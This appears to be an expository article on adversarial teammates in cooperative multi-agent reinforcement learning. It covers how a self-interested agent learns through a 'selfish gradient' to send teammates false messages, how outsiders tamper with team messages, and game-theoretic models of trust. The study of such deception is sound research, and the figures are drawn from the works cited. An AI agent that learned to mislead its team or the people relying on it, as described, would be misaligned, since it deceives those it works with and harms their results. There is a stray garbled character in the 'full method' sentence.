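# Communication with adversarial teammates in multi-agent reinforcement learning: trust, belief and knowing that an adversary is present

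## Cooperative teams, their messages and the adversarial teammate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. The agents may be robots, characters in a simulated game or programs that route vehicles. In a cooperative team, they all work for a common reward. Each agent usually perceives only part of the situation, so teams often do better when their members can send one another messages. A team that has learned to act on messages depends on the members who send them. An adversarial teammate is a member who has access to the team's channel but whose aims conflict with the team's, and it can exploit that dependence.

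### Learning with a partial view

A single learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and ends up in a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks the actions, and it learns by adjusting this policy to increase its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Chelărescu (2021) notes in *Deception in Social Learning* that when several agents learn at once, each agent's learning changes the environment in which the others learn, so the guarantees for a single learner no longer hold, although single-agent methods sometimes still work.

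In a small example search task, a building has four rooms, and a beacon is equally likely to be in any of them. Three robots stand in rooms 1, 2 and 3, and each can see only the room it is in. Each robot sends the others one report, "here" or "not here", and then goes to any room or stays put. The beacon is heavy, so the team earns a reward of 1 if at least two robots end up in its room, and 0 otherwise.

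The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by the following parts:

- $\mathbb{I}$, the set of agents (the three robots);
- $\mathbb{S}$, the set of states, with a starting distribution $b_0$ (where the beacon and the robots are);
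- $\mathbb{A}_i$, the actions open to agent $i$ (the reports it can send and the rooms it can go to);
- $T$, the probability that a joint action leads from one state to another (here the robots arrive where they head for, and the beacon stays where it is);
- $R$, the reward for a joint action in a state, a single number for the whole team, which is what makes the problem cooperative;
- $\mathbb{O}_i$, the observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$, their probabilities (the contents of its own room and the others' reports);
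- $\mathcal{H}$, the number of steps, and $\gamma$, the discount on later rewards (one step for reporting and one for moving, with $\gamma = 1$).

No agent sees the state. It has only its history $h_i$, the record of its own actions and observations so far, and its local policy $\pi_i$ turns that history into an action. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one local policy per agent. Its value, once the team has the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ and takes the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \pi(\mathbf{h})$, is

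$$V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \mathbf{h}, b_0)\Big[R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid \mathbf{a}, s)\sum_{\mathbf{o}} P(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')\,V^{\pi}(\mathbf{hao})\Big].$$

The sum covers every state that is possible given the robots' joint history, weights each by its probability, and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. No robot can compute this sum alone, because none has access to the joint history.

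With honest reports, the best joint policy in the search task has value 1, because either some robot sees the beacon and reports it, or none does and the beacon must be in room 4. Without reports, the best value is 3/4, which is 1/4 lower. A robot that sees nothing goes to one fixed neighbour (robot 2 to room 1, robot 3 to room 2, robot 1 to room 3), and the team fails only when the beacon is in room 4. The gain from messages can be of a similar order in simulations with learning agents. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) gives results for a grid-world task where six agents had to cover one side of a map. A cooperative team had an average return of 52.9 with messages and 38.9 without, though the second figure varied a good deal.

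Finding good joint policies is hard. Amato classifies solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally as NEXP-complete, which means the worst-case effort is essentially doubly exponential. For example, suppose the search lasts three moves and the robots send no messages. Each robot then has four actions and eight possible observations per step (four rooms, with or without a beacon). A crude count of one robot's deterministic policies, $|\mathbb{A}_i|^{|\mathbb{O}_i|^{\mathcal{H}}}$, gives $4^{512}$, a number with 309 digits, and the number of joint policies for all three robots is larger still.

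### Training together, acting apart

Nobody searches that space exhaustively. The most common approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. While the agents train, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls the idea vague and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He counts as centralised training any use of information or coordination during learning that the agents lack at execution. In the search task, the training program could use the beacon's location to score every move, even though the robots never have that information.

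This arrangement fixes the robots' policy before deployment. If every teammate was honest in training, acting on a report always helped, so training gave the robots no reason to learn how to handle a false one.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) models messages as extra actions. Each agent chooses an environment action and a communication action, which the other agents observe but which does not directly affect the environment or the reward. The messages have no preset meanings, so the agents must learn a protocol, a mapping between situations and signals. A protocol is hard to find by chance because a useful message brings reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. If the receiver does not, training discourages the sender from sending it again.

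Training can give agents more help in learning to communicate over a continuous channel than over a discrete one. On a continuous channel, a message is a list of real numbers that goes straight from the sender into the receiver's neural network. Training can then work out how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error and pass that information, the gradient, back into the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that this in effect turns the agents into one large network, in which each has access to the other's internal states. A discrete channel carries symbols from a finite set, such as "here" and "not here". A choice between symbols has no gradient, so the agents learn only from the task reward, and each treats the others as part of its environment. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement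 Learning with Communication* (2022) describes the same obstacle where agents learn whether to send a message at all.

Some systems use both continuous and discrete messages. In differentiable inter-agent learning, a method from Foerster and colleagues, agents exchange noisy real-valued messages during training so that gradients can flow between them. At execution, each positive value becomes 1 and every other value becomes 0. A study may therefore describe its channel as discrete even though the agents learned their protocol over a continuous one. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reports results suggesting that message size significantly affects discrete communication but has a negligible effect on continuous communication.

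An adversary can also benefit from a differentiable channel. Blumenkamp and Prorok used one to show that a self-interested agent can learn to send its teammates false messages.

In economics, cheap talk is non-binding communication that, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*, affects payoffs only through listeners' responses. Babbling is the outcome in which messages carry no usable information and receivers ignore them. In the formal version in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), the sender's choice of message does not depend on the true state, and the receiver acts on its prior expectations. The reports in the search task are cheap talk, but with honest robots they are still worth a quarter of the attainable reward.

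### Four threats to a message

A robot can receive a false report because of noise, message tampering, a self-interested teammate or a teammate rewarded for the team's failure. Only the last two involve an adversarial teammate.

Noise is not designed to make the team fail. Suppose interference flips robot 3's report one time in ten while everything else works. A flipped report makes the team fail only when the beacon is in room 3 or room 4, so the team still succeeds 95% of the time.

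In message tampering, an outsider alters messages in transit while the teammates stay honest. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies an attacker who alters the messages one victim receives and must choose which to change, and when, to avoid detection. Studies differ considerably in what they allow such attackers to do. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) lets the attacker replace a limited number of messages with anything, on the grounds that many realistic and stealthy attacks are not small numerical changes. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) has an attacker change each message with probability $p$, by an unbounded amount, and covers both adversarial and non-adversarial changes. The distinction between tampering and noise therefore depends partly on how much the attacker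 knows about the agents.

If an outsider flips every report from robot 3, the team's success rate falls to one half. The team loses every search where the beacon is in room 3 or 4. It still wins the others, because robot 3 is honest and comes to help with the lifting.

A self-interested teammate maximises its own reward and disregards everyone else's. Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that such an agent is not necessarily adversarial by design. It may be harmless when agents have nothing to compete for, but conflict arises when they compete for a limited pool of reward. For example, a robot that earns a point for each room it is the first to search has a reason to report rooms as searched when they are not.

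A teammate rewarded for the team's failure has no such harmless case. In the simplest version, its reward is the negative of the team's reward, so anything that raises the team's reward lowers its own.

Both kinds of teammate can also do harm through actions. Noise and tampering cannot do this directly, since the agents themselves still act for the team. Some studies deliberately rule out harmful actions. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) restricts its adversarial agents to malicious messages, which makes anomalies harder to detect because the agents' movements don't give them away. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), by contrast, points out that message attacks do not apply where agents do not communicate, a common assumption in mainstream algorithms. Its own attack requires direct control of an agent, according to the comparison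 in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a weaker attacker who slightly distorts what the victims' sensors register. Distorted sensors are a related but separate problem, because no teammate has sent anything false.

In the search task, an adversarial teammate does more harm by both lying and refusing to help than by doing either alone. If robot 3 reports honestly but refuses to lift, the team loses nothing, because two robots are enough. If it sends false reports but moves as an honest robot would, success is one half, the same as when the outsider flips its reports. If it does both, the other two robots can no longer count on its help when the beacon is in room 1 or 2. In those cases one honest robot receives two contradictory claims of "here", which never happened in honest training. If that robot goes to the wrong room half the time,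 success falls to one quarter, which is worse than the one half that two honest robots could reach without messages.

To the agent receiving messages, tampering and a teammate whose only attack is to send false reports look alike. A defence against one may well work against the other, but not always. A digital signature can expose a message that someone altered in transit, but it cannot expose a false report signed by the teammate that sent it.

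A clumsy robot with a bad camera can send false reports without being an adversary, and excluding it from the lifting would be a mistake. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, discuss agents that must work with partners they have never met, and remark that such an agent might have to behave differently towards an adversary than towards a partner with low skill.

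### What the team knows

The phrase "known-adversary setting" has no settled definition. The sensible reading is broad and means that the team knows an adversary is or may be present, whether or not it knows which teammate that is. Three conditions then need separate names.

- *Unsuspected*: the team does not expect an adversary.
- *Present*: the team knows that an adversary is there but not who it is, as in hidden-role games such as Werewolf.
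- *Identified*: the team knows which teammate it is.

When robot 3 can send false reports and refuse to lift, the team's success rate in the unsuspected condition is one quarter. If robots 1 and 2 know that robot 3 is the adversary, they exchange honest reports with each other and disregard robot 3. If neither sees the beacon, they both go to whichever of rooms 3 and 4 they agreed on beforehand. This raises the success rate to three quarters. Doing the opposite of what robot 3 reports would not help, because an adversary that expected this would change its reports. The success rate in the present condition is harder to calculate because it depends on how the adversary plays against a team that is looking for it.

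In 2021, Chelărescu asked whether a group could avoid exploitation by forming a coalition against an identified enemy, but left the question open.

It is also easy to confuse what the designer of an experiment knows with what the agents know. The designer always knows about the adversary, having put it there, but the agents may have been told nothing. For example, in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, the victim does not know which messages are false, but the problem statement includes the number of attacked messages. Fujimoto and colleagues ask the designer to make further assumptions about how often new adversaries join, how diverse they are and how the reward should account for their number and type. The agents need not receive any of this information as an observation.

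Agents can also learn to respond to an adversary without being told which teammate it is. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team, then held its policies fixed while a self-interested agent took one place in it, which is the unsuspected condition. In a later phase, called re-adaptation, they let the cooperative agents resume training with that agent still in the team. This further training adjusts the team's policies to that agent's messages, even though no label identifies it. If the adversary always occupies the same place or has a recognisable way of signalling, the result may come close to the identified condition. Conversely, an announcement that "robot 3 is the adversary" does not help a policy that has no input for it or never had occasion to use it in training.

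A claim that knowledge of an adversary helps is hard to interpret unless we know what the study's designer assumed, what the agents observed, and what they could learn from their training.

### Belief and trust

Belief is the probability an agent assigns to each possibility, such as a teammate being adversarial, given what it has seen. Trust is how far the agent lets a received message change its action. More suspicion of a teammate does not always mean less trust in its messages.

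Suppose robot 3 has a broken arm, so it can report but not lift, and robots 1 and 2 think there is a 40% chance that it is adversarial. Neither of them sees the beacon. Robot 3 reports "here". If it is honest, the beacon is in room 3. If it is an adversary that always reports falsely, the beacon is in room 4. Room 3 therefore has a 60% chance, whereas ignoring the report would leave each room at 50%. Both robots should go to room 3, acting fully on the message even though they strongly suspect its sender.

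Farrell and Rabin describe a milder case. A job applicant wants her employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot handle. The employer knows about this bias but can still learn something from what she says, provided it is imprecise and the bias is not too large. Low trust can also come from a noisy channel rather than from suspicion of the sender. If the channel flips half of all reports, even the most loyal teammate's messages are worthless.

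In many trained teams, neither trust nor belief is stored as a readable number. A neural network maps messages to actions, and any trust is spread over its weights. Researchers can still estimate trust by changing the message and recording how much the action changes. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues proposed a class of such measures in 2019 under the name positive listening, which Lazaridou and Baroni explain as the extent to which a signal affects the receiver's states and behaviour. In this setting, positive listening is close to a measure of trust, but it does not measure belief. A robot that always goes where the reports point may have estimated that deception is unlikely, or its policy may have no way of representing the chance of deception.

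## How a teammate learns to send misleading messages

A self-interested teammate may have a reason to send false reports, but it still has to learn which ones work. Blumenkamp and Prorok showed one way it can learn this through training. They placed a self-interested agent in a trained team whose policies stayed fixed. The agent learned to send messages that misled its teammates about where it had been or where it was heading, and it received more than twice as much reward as when it could not send messages.

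### The channel and the selfish gradient

Researchers had usually put agents with different rewards into separate learning systems, so no gradient could pass from one agent to another through the channel. Blumenkamp and Prorok instead connected all the agents through a graph neural network, which treats each agent as a node and each communication link as an edge. Two agents have a link when they are close enough together. At every step, each agent's encoder turns what the agent sees into a list of numbers, which is its message. Agent $i$ then receives

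$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K} [\mathbf{S}^k \mathbf{X}]_i \,\mathbf{H}^i_k ,$$

where the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the agents' messages, $\mathbf{S}$ records who has a link to whom, its power $\mathbf{S}^k$ reaches agents $k$ links away, and $\mathbf{H}^i_k$ holds learned weights for messages from that distance. A further network turns the result into probabilities for the agent's actions. The receiver gets a weighted total of the messages, with no list of who sent what.

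The cooperative agents share one set of parameters, $\theta^c$, which training adjusts to maximise the sum of everyone's returns. The self-interested agent, agent $n$, has its own parameters $\theta^n$. While $\theta^c$ stays fixed, it learns by following the gradient

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j_{\theta^c\theta^n}(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^j(a^j \mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a^j$, given all the agents' observations $z$. The advantage $A^n$ is the amount by which agent $n$ does better than expected. An ordinary self-interested learner would have only the term for its own action, $j = n$, but this sum also includes a term for every teammate. Since a teammate's parameters are fixed, changing $\theta^n$ can affect that teammate's action only through the messages it receives. So if a teammate's action turns out well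 for agent $n$, the update changes agent $n$'s messages to make the teammate more likely to repeat it.

Suppose the self-interested agent is about to explore corridor A, which has ten unvisited cells, and a teammate must choose between A and another corridor, B. If the teammate chooses B, the self-interested agent gets all ten points. If the teammate chooses A, they split the cells and it gets five. Let the message be a single number $m$, and let the teammate choose B with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. At $m = 0$ the odds are even and the self-interested agent expects 7.5 points, so the advantage is $+2.5$ when the teammate picks B and $-2.5$ when it picks A. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $m$ is $1-p = 0.5$ for B and $-p = -0.5$ for A. The teammate's term in the gradient is then

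$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-2.5) = 1.25 .$$

This is positive, so training raises $m$. The calculation has no term for whether the message is true. If a high $m$ meant "corridor A is already covered" in the honest team, the agent has begun to send a false report.

Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that following this gradient leads to a local maximum of the self-interested agent's expected return, provided that the updates are slow enough and the value estimate has a suitable form. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will be deceptive at that maximum, so the experiments are needed to test this. The self-interested agent cannot change its teammates' networks, but its training algorithm needs access to them because the gradient passes through them. An adversary joining somebody else's team might not have that access.

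### What the false messages gained and cost

In both coverage tasks, six agents move around a 24-by-24 grid, and an agent earns a point whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited. Each agent observes its own trail but not the others' trails, so it depends on messages to find out where they have been. In plain coverage, randomly placed obstacles fill 40% of the grid. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid, all agents start on the left, and only cells on the right earn points. The third task, path planning, puts sixteen agents in a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each agent has its own goal and earns a point for every step it spends there, up to 50 per episode. Only one agent fits in a cell, so the agents must avoid blocking one another.

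The table gives the average return per agent that Blumenkamp and Prorok measured over 100 test episodes.

| Task | Agents | Honest team | Honest team, no channel | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After re-adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cooperative | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
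| Split coverage | Cooperative | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Cooperative | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested | – | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

When the self-interested agent could not send messages, it had a lower return than its average teammate in all three tasks. Being able to send them raised its return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning, and it then far outperformed its teammates.

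The comparison with the silent agent is more reliable than the comparison with the honest team, because the honest-team figures for the coverage tasks probably come from five agents, not six. Six agents averaging 67.1 points would have covered about 403 cells, but the plain coverage grid has only about 346 free cells. If the honest team had five agents, the self-interested agent was a sixth explorer and would have taken some of the points even without lying. Compared with a silent self-interested agent, one that sent false messages reduced each cooperative agent's return by about 22% in coverage, 27% in split coverage and 68% in path planning.

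These losses matter more to whoever deployed the team in some tasks than in others. In plain coverage, five cooperative agents and one self-interested agent together earned about 339 points when the self-interested agent was silent and 332 when it sent messages. In split coverage, the total was 265 both times. The false messages transferred points from the team to the deceiver, but nearly every cell was still visited. The test episodes were long enough for a single agent to visit every free cell, so these totals do not show whether the work took longer. In path planning, the total fell from about 438 to 171. The deceiver gained 20 points while its fifteen teammates lost 287 between them, so an agent that only wants a clear path for itself can cause losses much larger than its own gain.

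The self-interested agent also trained for longer than the team had: 40 million steps compared with 20 million in plain coverage, 15 million compared with 2 million in split coverage, and 35 million compared with 16 million in path planning. An adversary that had to learn on a deployed team would be unlikely to get millions of steps before anyone noticed. It is also unclear how often a new training run would produce an equally successful deceiver, because the spread that Blumenkamp and Prorok report is the variation between test episodes of the final model.

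### Reading the messages

We cannot tell from a higher return what the messages contained, and the messages are lists of numbers that people cannot read. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained a decoder, which they call an interpreter, to take an agent's message and reconstruct the observation behind it, such as a map of the cells the agent had covered. They trained it on 50,000 samples from cooperative agents, then gave it the self-interested agent's messages.

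Blumenkamp and Prorok scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, which is 1 when the reconstruction ranks all the right cells above all the wrong ones. In plain coverage, the decoder scored 0.82 on cooperative agents' messages and 0.29 on the self-interested agent's. The scores were 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning, where the decoder had to recover an agent's goal. They conclude that the cooperative agents' messages were truthful and the self-interested agent's were false.

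The decoder's poor scores alone do not establish that the self-interested agent's messages were misleading. That agent had its own encoder, and training could have moved its messages into a range of values that no honest agent ever used. The decoder would still output a map, but the map might mean nothing, so the scores could be poor even if the messages were honest.

There are two reasons to think the messages did mislead. First, the teammates' policies were fixed, so they too could only read messages in the code they had learned from one another, and a message's effect depended on what it meant to them. Second, Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder on the output of the graph neural network, after an agent has combined its own information with what it received, to reconstruct each agent's picture of what the whole team had covered. When the self-interested agent sent messages, its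 teammates' pictures contained false information. This is better evidence than the messages themselves because it comes from the receiving side. However, the decoder was trained on a particular code, and an unusual message could affect the decoder and the teammate differently.

Blumenkamp and Prorok compared the learned messages with silence. A comparison with random messages would also have helped, because a frozen team might do badly if one member sent it noise. However, noise would not so readily explain why the sender's own return more than doubled.

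### Why competition is enough

In the corridor example, the incentive to mislead disappears if the self-interested agent gets the same number of points wherever its teammate goes, because both advantages are then zero and so is the teammate's term in the gradient. More generally, the incentive disappears whenever $A^n$ does not depend on what the teammate does. The average of $\nabla \log \pi^j$ over the teammate's possible actions is always zero, because the probabilities of those actions add up to one. Multiplying it by an $A^n$ that is the same for every action still gives an average of zero, so on average this term does not push the messages in any direction.

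In one experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok divided a grid so that agents on either side could exchange messages but could not reach each other's cells. They put the self-interested agent on the left and the cooperative agents on the right. The self-interested agent learned to cover its own side, its teammates' return stayed level, and being able to send messages made no difference. When they put it on the right with the others, sending messages gave it an advantage again.

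The control supports their claim that such an agent turns adversarial only under competition. In the coverage tasks, the agents compete for a common pool of unvisited cells. In path planning, they compete for space on the way to their goals, but nobody else can earn points at an agent's goal. The control shows only that the agent's messages did no harm to teammates who could manage without them. A self-interested agent isn't necessarily honest without competition, because it then has no incentive to be informative either. A team that needed its information might do worse.

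The only reward here was for covering cells or standing on a goal, whereas some researchers reward agents directly for creating false beliefs in others. False messages were useful because they moved teammates out of the way. A designer inspecting the reward function would therefore see no sign of malice.

For this reason a definition based on intent would be hard to apply. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, define misaligned communication as messages on an established channel that harm the recipient's performance, even if no one intends harm and no adversary is present. The self-interested agent's messages qualify, and so would an honest mistake by a robot with a bad camera. The definition makes the harm measurable but leaves open whether the sender will cause it again.

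### When the team resumes training

Up to this point the cooperative agents were in the unsuspected condition. After re-adaptation, the team recovered most of what it had lost. Its average return rose from 45.6 to 60.8 in coverage, from 34.8 to 50.8 in split coverage and from 8.9 to 27.1 in path planning. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe this as on a par with the purely cooperative team. In plain coverage, the five cooperative agents still fell short by 6.3 points each, or about 32 in total, which is close to the 33 points the self-interested agent earned. The remaining loss is roughly the share of cells that the self-interested agent covered itself.

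The self-interested agent ended up doing worse than when it could not send messages. Its return fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6 in the three tasks, compared with 45.5, 27.6 and 17.8 when it was silent. If its teammates had only learned to ignore its messages, it would probably have done about as well as when it was silent. They may have learned to use its messages against it, perhaps by heading for the areas it falsely reported as covered. They may also have become better at the task with more training, which would leave fewer cells for the self-interested agent. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

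The cooperative agents had no label for the adversary and did not receive the messages separately, so they could not learn a rule such as "ignore agent 6". But the decoder scores suggest that the self-interested agent's messages looked quite different from honest ones, and the team could have learned to discount them on that basis. Because the cooperative agents share parameters and trained together, they could also have switched to new signals, leaving the self-interested agent to send false reports in a code they no longer used. Either change would have brought the team close to the identified condition.

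What the team learned may not transfer to a different adversary. The paper does not state outright whether the self-interested agent kept learning during re-adaptation, but Blumenkamp and Prorok list joint optimisation of both sides as future work, which suggests that it did not. If the agent was fixed, the study shows a deceiver learning to exploit a fixed team and then the team learning to beat a fixed deceiver, but not where the contest would end if both sides kept learning. One further test would be to train a new self-interested agent against the re-adapted team. Another would be to measure how the re-adapted team performs when every teammate is honest, since a team that has become suspicious might have lost some of the benefit of communicating.

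In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, a single self-interested agent could mislead its teammates even though the teams had learned to communicate and act at the same time. Piazza and colleagues suggest that learning both together may make agents less vulnerable to misaligned messages, because their partners' early messages are often mistaken, but any protection this gave the teams was not enough.

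The outcome is hard to predict with several self-interested agents. They would add more false messages to the totals that their teammates receive, but in a coverage task they would also compete with each other for the same cells, and each would gain by misleading all the others. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave other proportions of cooperative and self-interested agents to future work. Other researchers have since tested defences in the same coverage task.

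### When an outsider alters the messages

An outsider who tampers with messages exploits the same reliance, but has no cells to cover or goal to reach. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studied an outsider that had recordings of a team's observations, messages and actions but no access to its networks or rewards. This attacker learned to alter messages between honest robots without interacting with them. An attacker can therefore mislead a team without access to the teammates' networks, which the selfish gradient requires, if it can learn a good enough imitation of how the robots behave.

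Wu and colleagues also included the control that was missing above. For every learned change to the robots' 16-bit messages, they tested a random change to the same number of bits. In three simulated tasks, the learned changes reduced the team's reward more than the random ones, although the difference shrank when the attacker could change only a few bits. In one task, where predators chase prey that they can see only from nearby, random changes had almost no effect however many bits they altered. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the predators being able to fall back on their own observations. The learned changes still led the predators away from the prey. A team's tolerance of random errors is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with deliberate ones.

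The team repeated the comparison on small physical robots. In a task where one robot must tell another which coloured target to go to, the second robot averaged 0.34 contacts with the target under random changes and none under the learned ones. These results are averages over only three episodes. In another task, the averages for the learned changes also look like a copying error, because they are identical to those of a different task and do not match the results listed for the individual robots. The effect goes in the same direction for every robot, but the paper's headline figure of a 201% reduction in reward deserves little weight.

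The attacker in *Finding the Weakest Link* has full knowledge of an undefended team and ranks messages by how strongly small changes to them affect the values the receiver assigns to its actions. In 29 of 30 scenarios, altering the top-ranked messages did about as much harm as altering randomly chosen ones, or more. The harm was similar in many of these scenarios, so the advantage of choosing messages this way is often modest. The復full method, which also selects the victim and the moment, had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, with a mean improvement of 42% over other methods in those. The experiments do not isolate the choice of victim, so its contribution is unclear.

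The largest effects came in a simulation of up to twenty vehicles that crossed four junctions and shared their full observations. They had 0.14 collisions per episode without interference, and about 18 when the attacker altered messages to one vehicle at a time on about half of the steps. Some other attacks changed the vehicle's action at every attacked step but caused hardly any additional collisions. Changing an agent's action does little harm if the alternative is nearly as good, and in traffic it often doesn't matter whether a car waits now or a moment later. Blumenkamp and Prorok's gradient accounts for this through the advantage, which gives weight to a teammate's change of action only if it affects the self-interested agent's return.

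Teams that had learned to communicate with a few discrete symbols were harmed much less in the same simulation, with at most 0.67 collisions per episode. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, while the nearest symbols were 2 apart, so it could distort a symbol but never replace it with another. An adversarial teammate can send the wrong symbol, so this result does not show that learned symbols protect a team against one.

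Tampering sometimes helped the team. In a navigation task where three agents shared observations, the reward rose from 1.56 without interference to about 2 under several of the milder attacks. The trained team had evidently learned a poor way of doing the task, and the disturbance pushed it into a better one. The drop in reward under attack can therefore understate an attacker's influence over a team that already performed poorly.

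## What a message is worth when the sender may be an adversary

Blumenkamp and Prorok's teams lost reward because they kept acting on false messages. A game small enough to solve exactly makes it easiest to see how much of such a loss a better-informed listener could avoid.

### One sender and two doors

A prize worth 1 is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. A sender sees where it is and reports "left" or "right", and a listener then opens one door. With probability $q$ the sender is an adversary, which wants the listener to miss the prize and may report either door. Otherwise the sender is honest and reports what it saw. The listener knows $q$ but not whether the sender is honest.

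Suppose the adversary lies with probability $\ell$. The report is then false with probability $q\ell$. A listener who follows it wins with probability $1-q\ell$, a listener who does the opposite wins with probability $q\ell$, and a listener who ignores it and guesses wins half the time. The listener has to choose without knowing $\ell$, so it looks at the worst case for each rule. Following the report guarantees $1-q$, because the worst adversary lies every time. Doing the opposite guarantees only $q\ell = 0$, because an adversary that expected this would tell the truth. Guessing guarantees 1/2. Mixing the rules doesn't help either. If the listener follows the report with probability $f \geq 1/2$ and otherwise does the opposite, the worst case is $f(1-q) + (1-f)q$, which always lies between $1-q$ and 1/2. The listener's guaranteed value is therefore

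$$\max\left(1-q,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When $q$ is above 1/2, an adversary that always lied would make a mistake. At $q = 0.8$, a listener could do the opposite of every report and win 80% of the time. The adversary does better by lying with probability $1/(2q)$, which is 62.5% at $q = 0.8$, and telling the truth otherwise. The report is then false with probability $q \times 1/(2q) = 1/2$. The adversary's lies cancel out the information in honest reports, so after hearing "left" the listener still gives each door a probability of one half, and no rule for using the report can beat a guess. When $q$ is below 1/2, the adversary cannot cancel out all of this information, since even constant lying leaves the report right more often than wrong.

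This is babbling, and here it takes an adversary to produce it. In ordinary cheap talk, babbling can arise without one, as Sobel (2007) shows in *Signaling Games*. If the listener always opens the left door, whatever it hears, the sender loses nothing by sending messages at random. If the sender does send messages at random, the listener learns nothing from them and loses nothing by always opening the left door. Neither has a reason to change alone, so this is an equilibrium, and Sobel points out that this is true even when the two have identical interests. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) likewise lists babbling as an equilibrium that always exists in cheap talk. It disappears from the two-door game for $q$ below 1/2 only because the honest sender there has to tell the truth. Two learning agents with no such rule could settle into babbling even if both are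 loyal.

### What the listener can do instead

Suppose the sender is an adversary with probability $q = 0.3$. In the unsuspected condition, the listener follows every report and the adversary always lies, so the listener wins 70% of the time. In the present condition, the listener knows $q$, but following every report still gives the best guaranteed win rate, 70%. In the identified condition, the listener knows which kind of sender it has. It follows an honest sender and always wins, and it ignores an adversary and guesses, winning half the time. Its overall win rate is therefore $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, or 85%.

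Suppose the listener can also open neither door and take a guaranteed reward of 0.8. In the unsuspected condition its choice stays the same, because it believes every report and expects 1 from following it. In the present condition it expects only 0.7 from following a report, so it takes the guaranteed reward. In the identified condition it follows honest senders and takes the guaranteed reward when the sender is an adversary, which gives an expected reward of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$.

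| Listener's value at $q = 0.3$ | Unsuspected | Present | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Two doors and a safe option worth 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

So knowing that an adversary is present helps only if the listener has a better alternative to following the report. Guessing is better if the adversary is likely enough. At $q = 0.7$, with no safe option, the unsuspecting listener gets 0.30, while the informed one gets 0.50 by ignoring the report and guessing. For a robot, the alternative might be its own sensors, a second teammate or a slower route that needs no advice.

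When the sender is honest, a listener that always takes the safe option earns 0.8, a fifth less than the 1 earned by the unsuspecting listener. It does better on average only if $q$ is above 0.2. A team that takes precautions therefore needs a fair idea of how common adversaries are.

The listener can also calculate the value of identifying the sender. With a safe option worth $s$, where $s$ is at least 1/2, the present condition is worth $\max(1-q, s)$ and the identified condition is worth $(1-q) + qs$. The difference is greatest when the two choices in the present condition are equally good, at $s = 1-q$. For example, when $q = 0.3$ and $s = 0.7$, identification raises the listener's value from 0.70 to 0.91. When $s is close to 1, the listener hardly needs the sender, so identifying it adds little.

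### Three senders and one adversary

The listener can compare reports from several senders instead of following just one. If two senders have seen the prize and exactly one of them is an adversary, the adversary contradicts the honest sender every time, so the listener hears one "left" and one "right" and has to guess. With three senders and one adversary, the two honest reports always agree, and the listener wins every time by following the majority. Knowing which sender is the adversary would not improve its result.

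Economists have studied the two-sender case with senders that are biased rather than adversarial. Sobel explains that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the listener can respond to disagreement in a way that neither sender likes, which is possible when the biases are small relative to the range of responses. The threat of such a response would not deter a sender that wants the listener to fail, because that sender would welcome any response that is bad for the listener.

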